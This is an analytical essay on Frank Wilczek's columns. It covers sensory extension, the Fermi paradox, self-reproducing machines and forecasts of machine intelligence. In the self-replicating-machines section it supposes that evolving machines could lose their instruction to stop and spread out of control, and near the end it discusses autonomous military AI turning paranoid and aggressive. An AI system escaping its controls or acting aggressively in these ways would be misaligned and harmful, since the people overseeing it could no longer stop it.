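Two experiments from 2025 show that people can gain a new signal without gaining a new kind of experience, and the reverse. In the first, Yuqian Ma, Tian Xue and colleagues made contact lenses that let people detect near-infrared light, with wavelengths of about 800 to 1,600 nanometres. An infrared photon has too little energy to trigger a cone, so the lenses contain tiny particles that absorb several infrared photons and give out a visible one. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* describes similar particles that researchers had earlier injected into the eyes of mice. People wearing the lenses could read flashing signals like Morse code and tell which direction the infrared came from. They did even better with their eyes shut, because near-infrared light passes through eyelids more easily than visible light does. But the lenses needed a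 strong infrared source and gave a blurred image.

In the formula, the lenses extend the sensitivities S_i(λ) to longer wavelengths without adding a fourth number, so wearers can confuse infrared with visible light. The glasses in *Enhancing the upconversion efficiency of NaYF4:Yb,Er microparticles for infrared vision applications* turn 980-nanometre infrared into green light, so a wearer can't tell by colour alone whether the light from a green patch is green or infrared. Ma's team also made a version that turned three infrared wavelengths into blue, green and red. Fu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision*, built a device that converts different infrared wavelengths into different familiar colours and stronger infrared into brighter light.

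Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, did the reverse. M cones, the middle of the three kinds, overlap so much in sensitivity with the other two that no natural light can excite them alone. The researchers mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each volunteer's retina and identified each one's type. They then tracked the eye's movements and aimed about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second at individual cells, trying to hit only M cones. The volunteers saw a square, nearly twice as wide as the full Moon, slightly to one side of where they were looking.

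Five people made 222 colour matches in the study. When the laser targeted M cones, they saw a blue-green so intense that they had to dilute it with white before even the purest ordinary blue-green would match it. They rated its saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for the ordinary light. When the researchers aimed the pulses two cones off target, the participants saw the laser's own colour instead. This control makes the result convincing despite the small group, three of whom co-wrote the paper. The new colour could probably be more intense, since the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the light absorbed by cones went to neighbouring cells.

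This gave the volunteers a new experience but no new information about the world. Its novelty was also limited, since they called the colour names such as "teal" and "green, a little blue". A wholly unfamiliar hue would be a bigger step. Newall argues in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?* that some people with a fourth kind of cone already see such hues, not just finer shades of the usual ones. This is hard to confirm from their descriptions, because nobody else has seen the colours.

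Gene therapy has given adult squirrel monkeys a third kind of cone, and the monkeys then made colour distinctions they could not make before, but they couldn't report what they saw. Fong and colleagues suggest a better test, in which the laser system could make some of a volunteer's cones respond as if they contained a new pigment, and the volunteer could describe the result.

Some evidence suggests that a recoded signal can change experience too. In 2005 Saskia Nagel and colleagues reported on people who had spent six weeks wearing a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north. The belt improved their performance on orientation tests, and half of the small group said their experience of space had changed. This is encouraging for Wilczek, because people would also have to come to perceive his flicker without decoding it.

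### Physics for dogs, birds and spiders

Wilczek thinks the senses also affect which theories a mind finds natural. In the 2015 NPR essay that features the self-aware Mario, he imagines dogs that have evolved high intelligence and language but still rely mainly on smell. They would have splendid chemistry sets and elaborate cuisines, but astronomy would hardly matter to them and geometry would seem alien. He thinks it would be "hopelessly difficult" for them to work back from smells to molecules and then to fundamental physics. Intelligent birds would outdo humans, because flight would teach them about three-dimensional space and inertia. Spiders sense distant prey through vibrations in a web, so intelligent spiders would struggle with particles but love field theory, which describes quantities spread through space.

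Wilczek is right that everyday experience can get in the way of understanding physics. Michael McCloskey and colleagues found in 1980 that many university students expected a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving. It is doubtful that birds would do better. Wilczek describes their surroundings as nearly frictionless, but a bird stays up by pushing against the air, and the air slows it down when it stops flapping. An intelligent bird might well conclude, as Aristotle did, that motion needs a continual push.

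The dogs are an even weaker case. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in infancy, held Newton's old professorship at Cambridge and lectured on optics. His career shows that a mind without vision can understand geometry, though not that a sightless species would have discovered it, since sighted people had already worked out the geometry he learned. Dogs would also learn about space by walking around obstacles, regardless of what they smelled. Humans can't sense magnetic fields directly, yet Michael Faraday developed the idea of a field, helped by iron filings, which form visible lines around a magnet.

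The senses therefore probably affect which ideas come first and how hard the others are to reach. There is little reason to think they set a permanent limit, and Wilczek recommends instruments and imagination as remedies. The essay complicates the main claim of *A Beautiful Question*, that the world embodies beautiful ideas. If the dogs could learn the same laws and find them "weird and alienating", some of the beauty must depend on the observer.

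### Robots, laptops and cyborgs

Devices can also let people use the senses they already have in a distant place. In his January 2016 column, "The coming technology of out-of-body experiences", Wilczek described taking part in the Nobel Week Dialogue in Sweden from his home in Massachusetts, through a robot that let people at the event interact with him. In a passage that MIT News quotes, he wrote that such experiences "will become even more compelling" with better sensors and motors.

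Two later columns are "Offloading will liberate our minds" (23 February 2017) and "We Are All Cyborgs" (14 October 2021). A cyborg is part organism and part machine. In 2015, Wilczek wrote for Edge that his laptop felt like an extension of his self because it stored his memories, served as "a sensory portal into the outside world" and did much of his mathematical work. In 2019, he predicted at Edge that people who use such devices from childhood will be cyborgs "from the very beginning" and will think differently from today's adults.

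Psychologists call physical actions that reduce the mental work of a task cognitive offloading. The University of Málaga's *Survey of Cognitive Offloading* gives two examples from Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert: setting a reminder on a phone and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Experiments give some support to the idea that offloading frees the mind. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people remembered a new file better if they had first saved the previous one on a computer. The benefit disappeared when they had reason to think the saving was unreliable. However, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues found in 2011 that people remembered facts less well when they expected the computer to keep them.

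Calling the laptop part of the mind is a stronger claim. The University of Cambridge's *Cognitive Offloading* connects offloading with the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who defended that claim in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who looks things up in a notebook when other people would remember them. They argued that if Otto always carries the notebook and trusts what is written in it, it is part of his memory. Wilczek's laptop comes fairly close to that standard. Critics reply that something can help a person think without being part of the thinking, much as glasses help people see without being part of the eye.

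Clark and Chalmers assume substrate independence, as Wilczek must for minds in silicon. Anyone who agrees with Seth that minds depend on living bodies will probably reject both the extended mind and minds in silicon. But Otto's notebook is supposed to hold beliefs, not feelings, so Wilczek can count his laptop as part of his mind without assuming that it experiences anything.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the same Edge meeting that household robots would soon sense things people can't, such as Wi-Fi signals, a person's breathing in another part of the room and the warm spot where someone had just been sitting. The computer designer Danny Hillis asked whether people wouldn't also have very different senses by then. Brooks didn't expect that within 10 or 20 years. Phones already extend people's senses in a modest way by measuring radio waves their owners can't feel and displaying the signal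 strength as bars.

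## Future minds: the columns on hidden civilisations and self-reproducing machines

In two other columns, Wilczek imagined minds and machines that, unlike his cyborgs, would not be even partly human, first on distant worlds and then on Earth. These columns don't always agree with the forecasts about artificial intelligence he has been making since 2006.

### How large a fast mind can be

The February 2018 column, "Intelligent life elsewhere? Maybe it's hiding", concerns the Fermi paradox, which is that the galaxy seems to have room for many technological civilisations, yet nobody has seen one. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" at Los Alamos in 1950. According to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), David Viewing was the first to spell out the paradox, in 1975.

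Wilczek had already presented the puzzle as one of timing in *A New Perspective on the Future of Human Evolution* (2006). He thought it highly probable that many millions of stars in the galaxy have Earth-like planets. Complex life has been evolving here for about a billion years, but a civilisation needs only about a century, one ten-millionth of that time, to become visible from far away. A different series of asteroid impacts could have made this happen hundreds of millions of years earlier or later. Some civilisations should therefore have become visible long ago.

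Hidden civilisations might not exist. In a passage of the column quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), Wilczek grants that we may be alone in the galaxy, but he suspects otherwise because intelligence brings "spectacular adaptive success". This is a weak reason, because the success of intelligence once it exists is little evidence of how often it arises, and anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that present uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence leaves a substantial chance that we are alone.

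If the others do exist, Wilczek thinks the speed of light may explain why we don't see them:

greatest distance between parts = speed of light × time between exchanges

A computer running at 10 gigahertz takes 10 billion steps a second, and light travels 3 centimetres in one step. Wilczek concludes that powerful thinkers whose parts need up-to-date information from one another must be about that small. The limit is much looser for slower minds:

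| Exchanges per second | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 3 centimetres |
| 1 million | 300 metres |
| 1,000 | 300 kilometres |
| 40 | 7,500 kilometres |

People stop noticing that a film is a series of still pictures at roughly forty frames a second. A mind working at that pace could have parts on different continents if its signals travelled at the speed of light. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, or 2.5 metres in a fortieth of a second.

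The arithmetic is correct, but the limit depends on how often the parts must exchange information, and a processor can take many steps between exchanges. If exchanges were needed only once every 10,000 steps, the limit at 10 gigahertz would be 300 metres. Engineers already run single AI models on chips spread across a room. The fastest and most tightly connected part of an advanced mind might have to be tiny, but the whole could be much larger.

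### Cold, dark and quiet

In 2006 Wilczek gave a different reason for silence. A quantum computer works only while its delicate quantum state survives, and heat and outside disturbances destroy it. A quantum mind, the future intelligence he imagined running on such a machine, might therefore use little energy and keep to the cold and the dark, "silent and isolated by necessity". In the 2018 column he keeps this idea and adds the argument about size. Cold also helps any computer, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. That minimum is about a hundredth as large in deep space as in a warm room.

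The two arguments are hard to combine. Packing very fast processors into a few centimetres concentrates their heat, which would disrupt a quantum mind. Today's quantum computers are also much slower than 10 gigahertz. Google's Willow chip of 2024 took about a microsecond for each round of error correction, long enough for light to travel 300 metres.

Wilczek also suggested that later minds might choose to be silent. Natural selection gave people drives to find mates and fend off threats, but a designed mind could have different motives. It might work out its best possible state and relive it forever, the temptation that Goethe's Faust faced. In Rough Type's *AI*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr called the 2018 version of this idea the "Ziggy Stardust Syndrome" and welcomed the thought that the ultimate intelligence would be "the ultimate introvert". Carr considers the usual picture of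 a conquering superintelligence anthropomorphic, but an introvert who wants to be left alone is a human type too.

### One exception is enough

The speed of light limits the size of one mind but not the number of minds. Human brains, for example, are small, and there are more than eight billion of them. A civilisation of walnut-sized minds could spread across the galaxy without any of them growing. It would have good reason to spread, because a single collision could destroy a mind that small. Copies around other stars would protect against that loss, and they wouldn't need to synchronise their thinking.

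One reader of Centauri Dreams complained that "a civilization is not a single agent", so a few dissenters could send out probes even if nearly everyone else preferred to stay home. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calls this mistake the "monocultural fallacy" and credits the argument against it to Michael Hart. To explain the silence, a habit that might plausibly keep one alien culture quiet has to hold for every culture of every species throughout its history. An exception could also spread quickly. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives an estimate of 650,000 years for crossing most of the galaxy, less than a thousandth of a billion-year head start.

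This is the main objection to Wilczek's explanation, and the replies only partly answer it. Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, points out that a civilisation may not stay keen to expand forever. *The Sustainability Solution* adds that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain. Either could leave much of the galaxy empty, but neither depends on fast minds being small.

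*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) offers a more useful reply. It argues that we can't safely assume every civilisation would refuse to expand, but that civilisations could expand quietly by using little power and avoiding planets with life. This would preserve Wilczek's idea of hidden civilisations but contradict his claim, which Carr quotes, that they would "expand inward".

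Centauri Dreams points out that even a civilisation that ends up quiet was presumably visible when it was young. Wilczek's position is stronger on this point. In the model in *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), faster progress shortens the period in which we could detect a civilisation, to about 20 years or less for the fastest. If a million civilisations arose at random times over the last billion years and each was visible for 20 years, on average only 0.02 of them would be visible at any moment, so it would be no surprise to have missed them all.

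Wilczek does not always expect advanced civilisations to hide. His website lists the column "Looking for signs of alien technology" (13 February 2020). The Common Reader's *More ways to solve the Fermi Paradox*, probably discussing that column, describes his suggestion that aliens might warm a planet with greenhouse gases, which astronomers could look for. In *Physics in 100 years* (2016), written for Physics Today, he expected robotic probes to carry human civilisation beyond the solar system. If people are likely to do this within a century or so, it is odd to expect every older civilisation to have remained in its own planetary system.

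### Machines that copy themselves

In "The Road to Self-Reproducing Machines" (2 September 2021), Wilczek argues that engineers have borrowed many of life's products, from the shapes of birds to networks of nerve cells, but not its deep structure. He takes his account of that structure from the biologist Paul Nurse: living things reproduce with small variations, and natural selection does the rest. The mathematician John von Neumann was working on machines that could do the same when he died in 1957. Wilczek describes three parts:

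- A is a machine that gathers materials and assembles things by following a program.
- B is a program that tells A how to make some desired product.
- C is a master program that tells A how to make A, B and C.

Von Neumann made C possible by using one description twice, a step that Wilczek leaves out. Otherwise, a program that fully described itself would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. The machine first follows the description to build its offspring, then copies the description without interpreting it and gives the offspring the copy. Cells use DNA in both ways, following its code to make proteins and duplicating it before they divide. Von Neumann lectured on the scheme in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

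The copied description also allows such machines to evolve. A change in a machine's description passes to every later generation, unlike a dent in its case. If the change makes the machine copy itself faster, its descendants will eventually outnumber the others. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann insisted on "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" partly to exclude trivial cases such as growing crystals.

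Wilczek makes von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine sound closer to practice than it was. Von Neumann worked out the details for a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules, where the machine never has to find or refine ore. *Go Forth and Replicate* describes the machine's core as a universal constructor, which can create any pattern given the right instructions. Wilczek places this automaton in "a bath of randomly scattered pieces", but the loose pieces belong to an earlier and much sketchier model.

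Wilczek imagines a self-reproducing machine that combines a 3D printer with a computer and collects its own material. It would have to make its own chips, which today takes an enormous factory. He hopes that molecular machines built from plans in DNA will bring the idea closer. The benefit would be exponential growth. If the machine and all its descendants each made one copy a year, there would be about a trillion of them after 40 years, which is why he mentions terraforming, the remaking of other worlds to suit life. After 66 doublings, the descendants of a one-tonne machine would weigh as much as the Moon, so they would run short of materials or energy well before then.

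Wilczek does not discuss loss of control, which is a serious omission because he suggests adding variation "either by deliberate programming or by loose quality control". In 2006 he described the "goal" of natural selection as "simply to keep going". Among machines that vary, selection would favour those that copied themselves most, including any that had lost the instruction to stop. Terraforming needs growth but not evolution, and engineers could largely prevent evolution by checking each copied description for errors. Wilczek's column contains only hopes, whereas early writers on self-replicators also had fears, according to *The Next Evolution*.

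Self-reproducing machines also make the Fermi paradox harder to resolve. Starting from a single probe, 37 doublings would produce enough for each of 100 billion stars to have one. The physicist Frank Tipler used such machines to argue that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist, as *More Recent Developments* describes. Wilczek believes that such machines are possible and that many older civilisations exist, so he has to suppose that none of those civilisations ever released a probe that we would have noticed.

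### Quantum minds and distant bodies

*Physics in 100 Years* (2015), an earlier and longer version of the Physics Today article, contains Wilczek's most adventurous ideas about future minds. He offered it as an exercise in "disciplined imagination", not an accurate forecast. Its predictions about physics have had mixed results so far. Astronomers detected gravitational waves within six months, but nobody has found the supersymmetric particles he expected.

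Wilczek suggests that a quantum mind could experience "mutually contradictory" states at once, explore different scenarios in parallel and revisit its past by running its computation backwards. The first two abilities are less powerful than they sound. A quantum computer can hold a combination of many possibilities, but reading it out gives only one, so a programmer has to make the wrong answers cancel out. The best quantum method still needs about 800 steps to find one item among a million with no clues, while an ordinary search needs 500,000 on average.

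A mind that revisited its past by reversing its whole computation would return to exactly its earlier state, with no knowledge of anything that came later. It would not know that it had returned unless it kept some memory out of the reversal.

A quantum mind's need for isolation also fits badly with Wilczek's remark at Edge in 2019 that interacting with the world is a very powerful way to learn. When such a mind observes its surroundings, they can disturb its quantum state. It would probably need an ordinary computer to deal with the world and a sealed quantum part for special problems, which is roughly how people use quantum computers now.

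Wilczek also predicted in 2015 that people who regularly use distant sensors and robots will feel that their identity extends beyond their bodies. He expected a "web of intelligence" to spread beyond Earth much sooner than settlements. Yet in 2018 he thought advanced minds would avoid expanding outward because they would "lose patience waiting for feedback". A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, which a person can tolerate. In that time a 10-gigahertz machine performs 26 billion steps, which would take a mind working at 40 steps a second about 20 years. People might therefore spread themselves across the solar system while much faster minds stayed compact.

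### Forecasts from 2006 to 2019

Wilczek has forecast the rise of machine intelligence at least five times:

| Year | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Within a century, the most capable information processors will not be human brains |
| 2009 | Supercomputers will match the capacity of brains, and better minds will design still better ones |
| 2015 | Within 100 years, there will be self-repairing computers, self-reproducing machines and quantum intelligence |
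| 2016 | Within 100 years, computers will become the colleagues and "ultimately the successors" of their human teachers |
| 2019 | Machines will take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake people |

Wilczek's forecasts all have machines overtaking people, but they differ on how soon. "Decades" fits the earlier forecasts, but "centuries" contradicts the one from 2006. *Homesteading in Hilbert Space* (2009) forecasts an "ascending spiral" of minds designing better minds but gives no date. That spiral is the usual mechanism for a singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and then improves very quickly. In 2019 Wilczek said he didn't think a singularity was imminent, which is consistent with the 2009 forecast if each improvement takes a long time.

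His standard for comparing machines with brains also changed. In 2009 he thought a supercomputer would have a capacity comparable to a brain's once it reached an exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second. By 2019 he no longer relied on raw calculating speed, and said that "the engineering substrate just isn't there". The American supercomputer Frontier reached an exaflop in 2022.

### Speed against connections

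Wilczek based this judgement on comparing the hardware of machines and brains. Machines are faster, more accurate and easier to extend. Brains make better use of three dimensions and repair themselves, but he expected engineers to catch up on both. He thought engineers could not soon match the way brains grow and connect. Nerve cells arise by repeated division and have thousands of connections each, whereas he estimated that a chip's units have perhaps a hundred. Learning then strengthens some connections and removes others. He wanted a new kind of engineering based on self-reproducing units, which helps explain his interest in von Neumann two years later.

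Wilczek's figure for how much faster computers are than brains is too high. He compared 10 billion transistor operations a second with the 40 pictures a second that a brain can tell apart, and called the difference at least a factor of a billion, "plus an order of magnitude". Ten billion divided by 40 is 250 million. The comparison is also uneven, because switching a transistor is a tiny operation, while seeing a picture takes a large part of the brain. A nerve cell can fire a few hundred times a second, so a transistor would be some tens of millions of times faster than a single nerve cell.

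The mistake hardly affects his conclusion, since he was conceding that machines are faster. His point about connections is more doubtful. A neural network's connections are numbers in a computer's memory, and one piece of circuitry can work through thousands of them in turn. The network's simulated units can therefore have as many connections as nerve cells do, however the chip is wired. Machines can use their speed to make up for sparse wiring, though moving all those numbers around takes energy, while a brain runs on about 20 watts.

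### The forecast in late 2026

Seven years later, an AI system has settled the decades-old question of how fast anyone can multiply large tables of numbers, and many researchers had not expected the answer.

That proof weakens the hardware argument for expecting slow progress. Today's AI systems run on chips made in clean rooms, which don't assemble themselves and are wired nothing like a brain. "Centuries" now seems very unlikely, although one proof doesn't show that AI has overtaken people in general. It also provides little evidence about the spiral Wilczek described in 2009, which needs machines that design better machines.

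Wilczek could still be right that self-assembly would make much better machines, since the proof doesn't test that. Mathematics also doesn't test the ability he admired most in people, learning by acting in a physical world. His argument may hold for a cheap, compact robot that learns as a child does, even though it was no help in predicting how soon machines would do original mathematics.

### Learning to live together

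Wilczek expected slow progress and welcomed it, because he thought it would give people and machines time to learn how to behave towards each other. He predicted decades of coexistence among enhanced humans, autonomous machines and networks, which he called an "ecology of intelligence". He considered it "very misguided" to think that anyone could program morality, because he thought people learn it by practice, as they learn to walk and talk. Talk of "us versus them" also seemed wrong to him, since people make these machines and will live closely with them.

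Today's chatbots partly support Wilczek's view. Their makers rely heavily on training, and hand-written rules alone would not have given the chatbots their grasp of moral language. But the models learned much of this from text, a route between programming and experience that he did not mention. Learning by doing works well when mistakes are small and the lessons stay useful. The bigger problem is that if models change greatly every few months, what people learn from living with one may not apply to the next.

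Wilczek worries most about military AI. In his 2015 answer for Edge, he started from David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, which he took to mean that behaviour is driven by incentives rather than logic alone. He expected armies to want autonomous weapons that are alert to threats and skilled at fighting them. He warned that if those qualities go even slightly wrong, they become paranoia and aggression, and researchers could end up creating armies of "powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs". He thought this the most plausible way for powerful AI to go wrong, partly because armed forces are rich and feel compelled to compete.

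This is a better argument than his case for slow progress, because it doesn't depend on how closely chips resemble brains. It also undermines his hopes for coexistence. Rival armies have reasons to deploy new systems before anyone has had decades to learn from the old ones, and an autonomous weapon's early mistakes could kill people.
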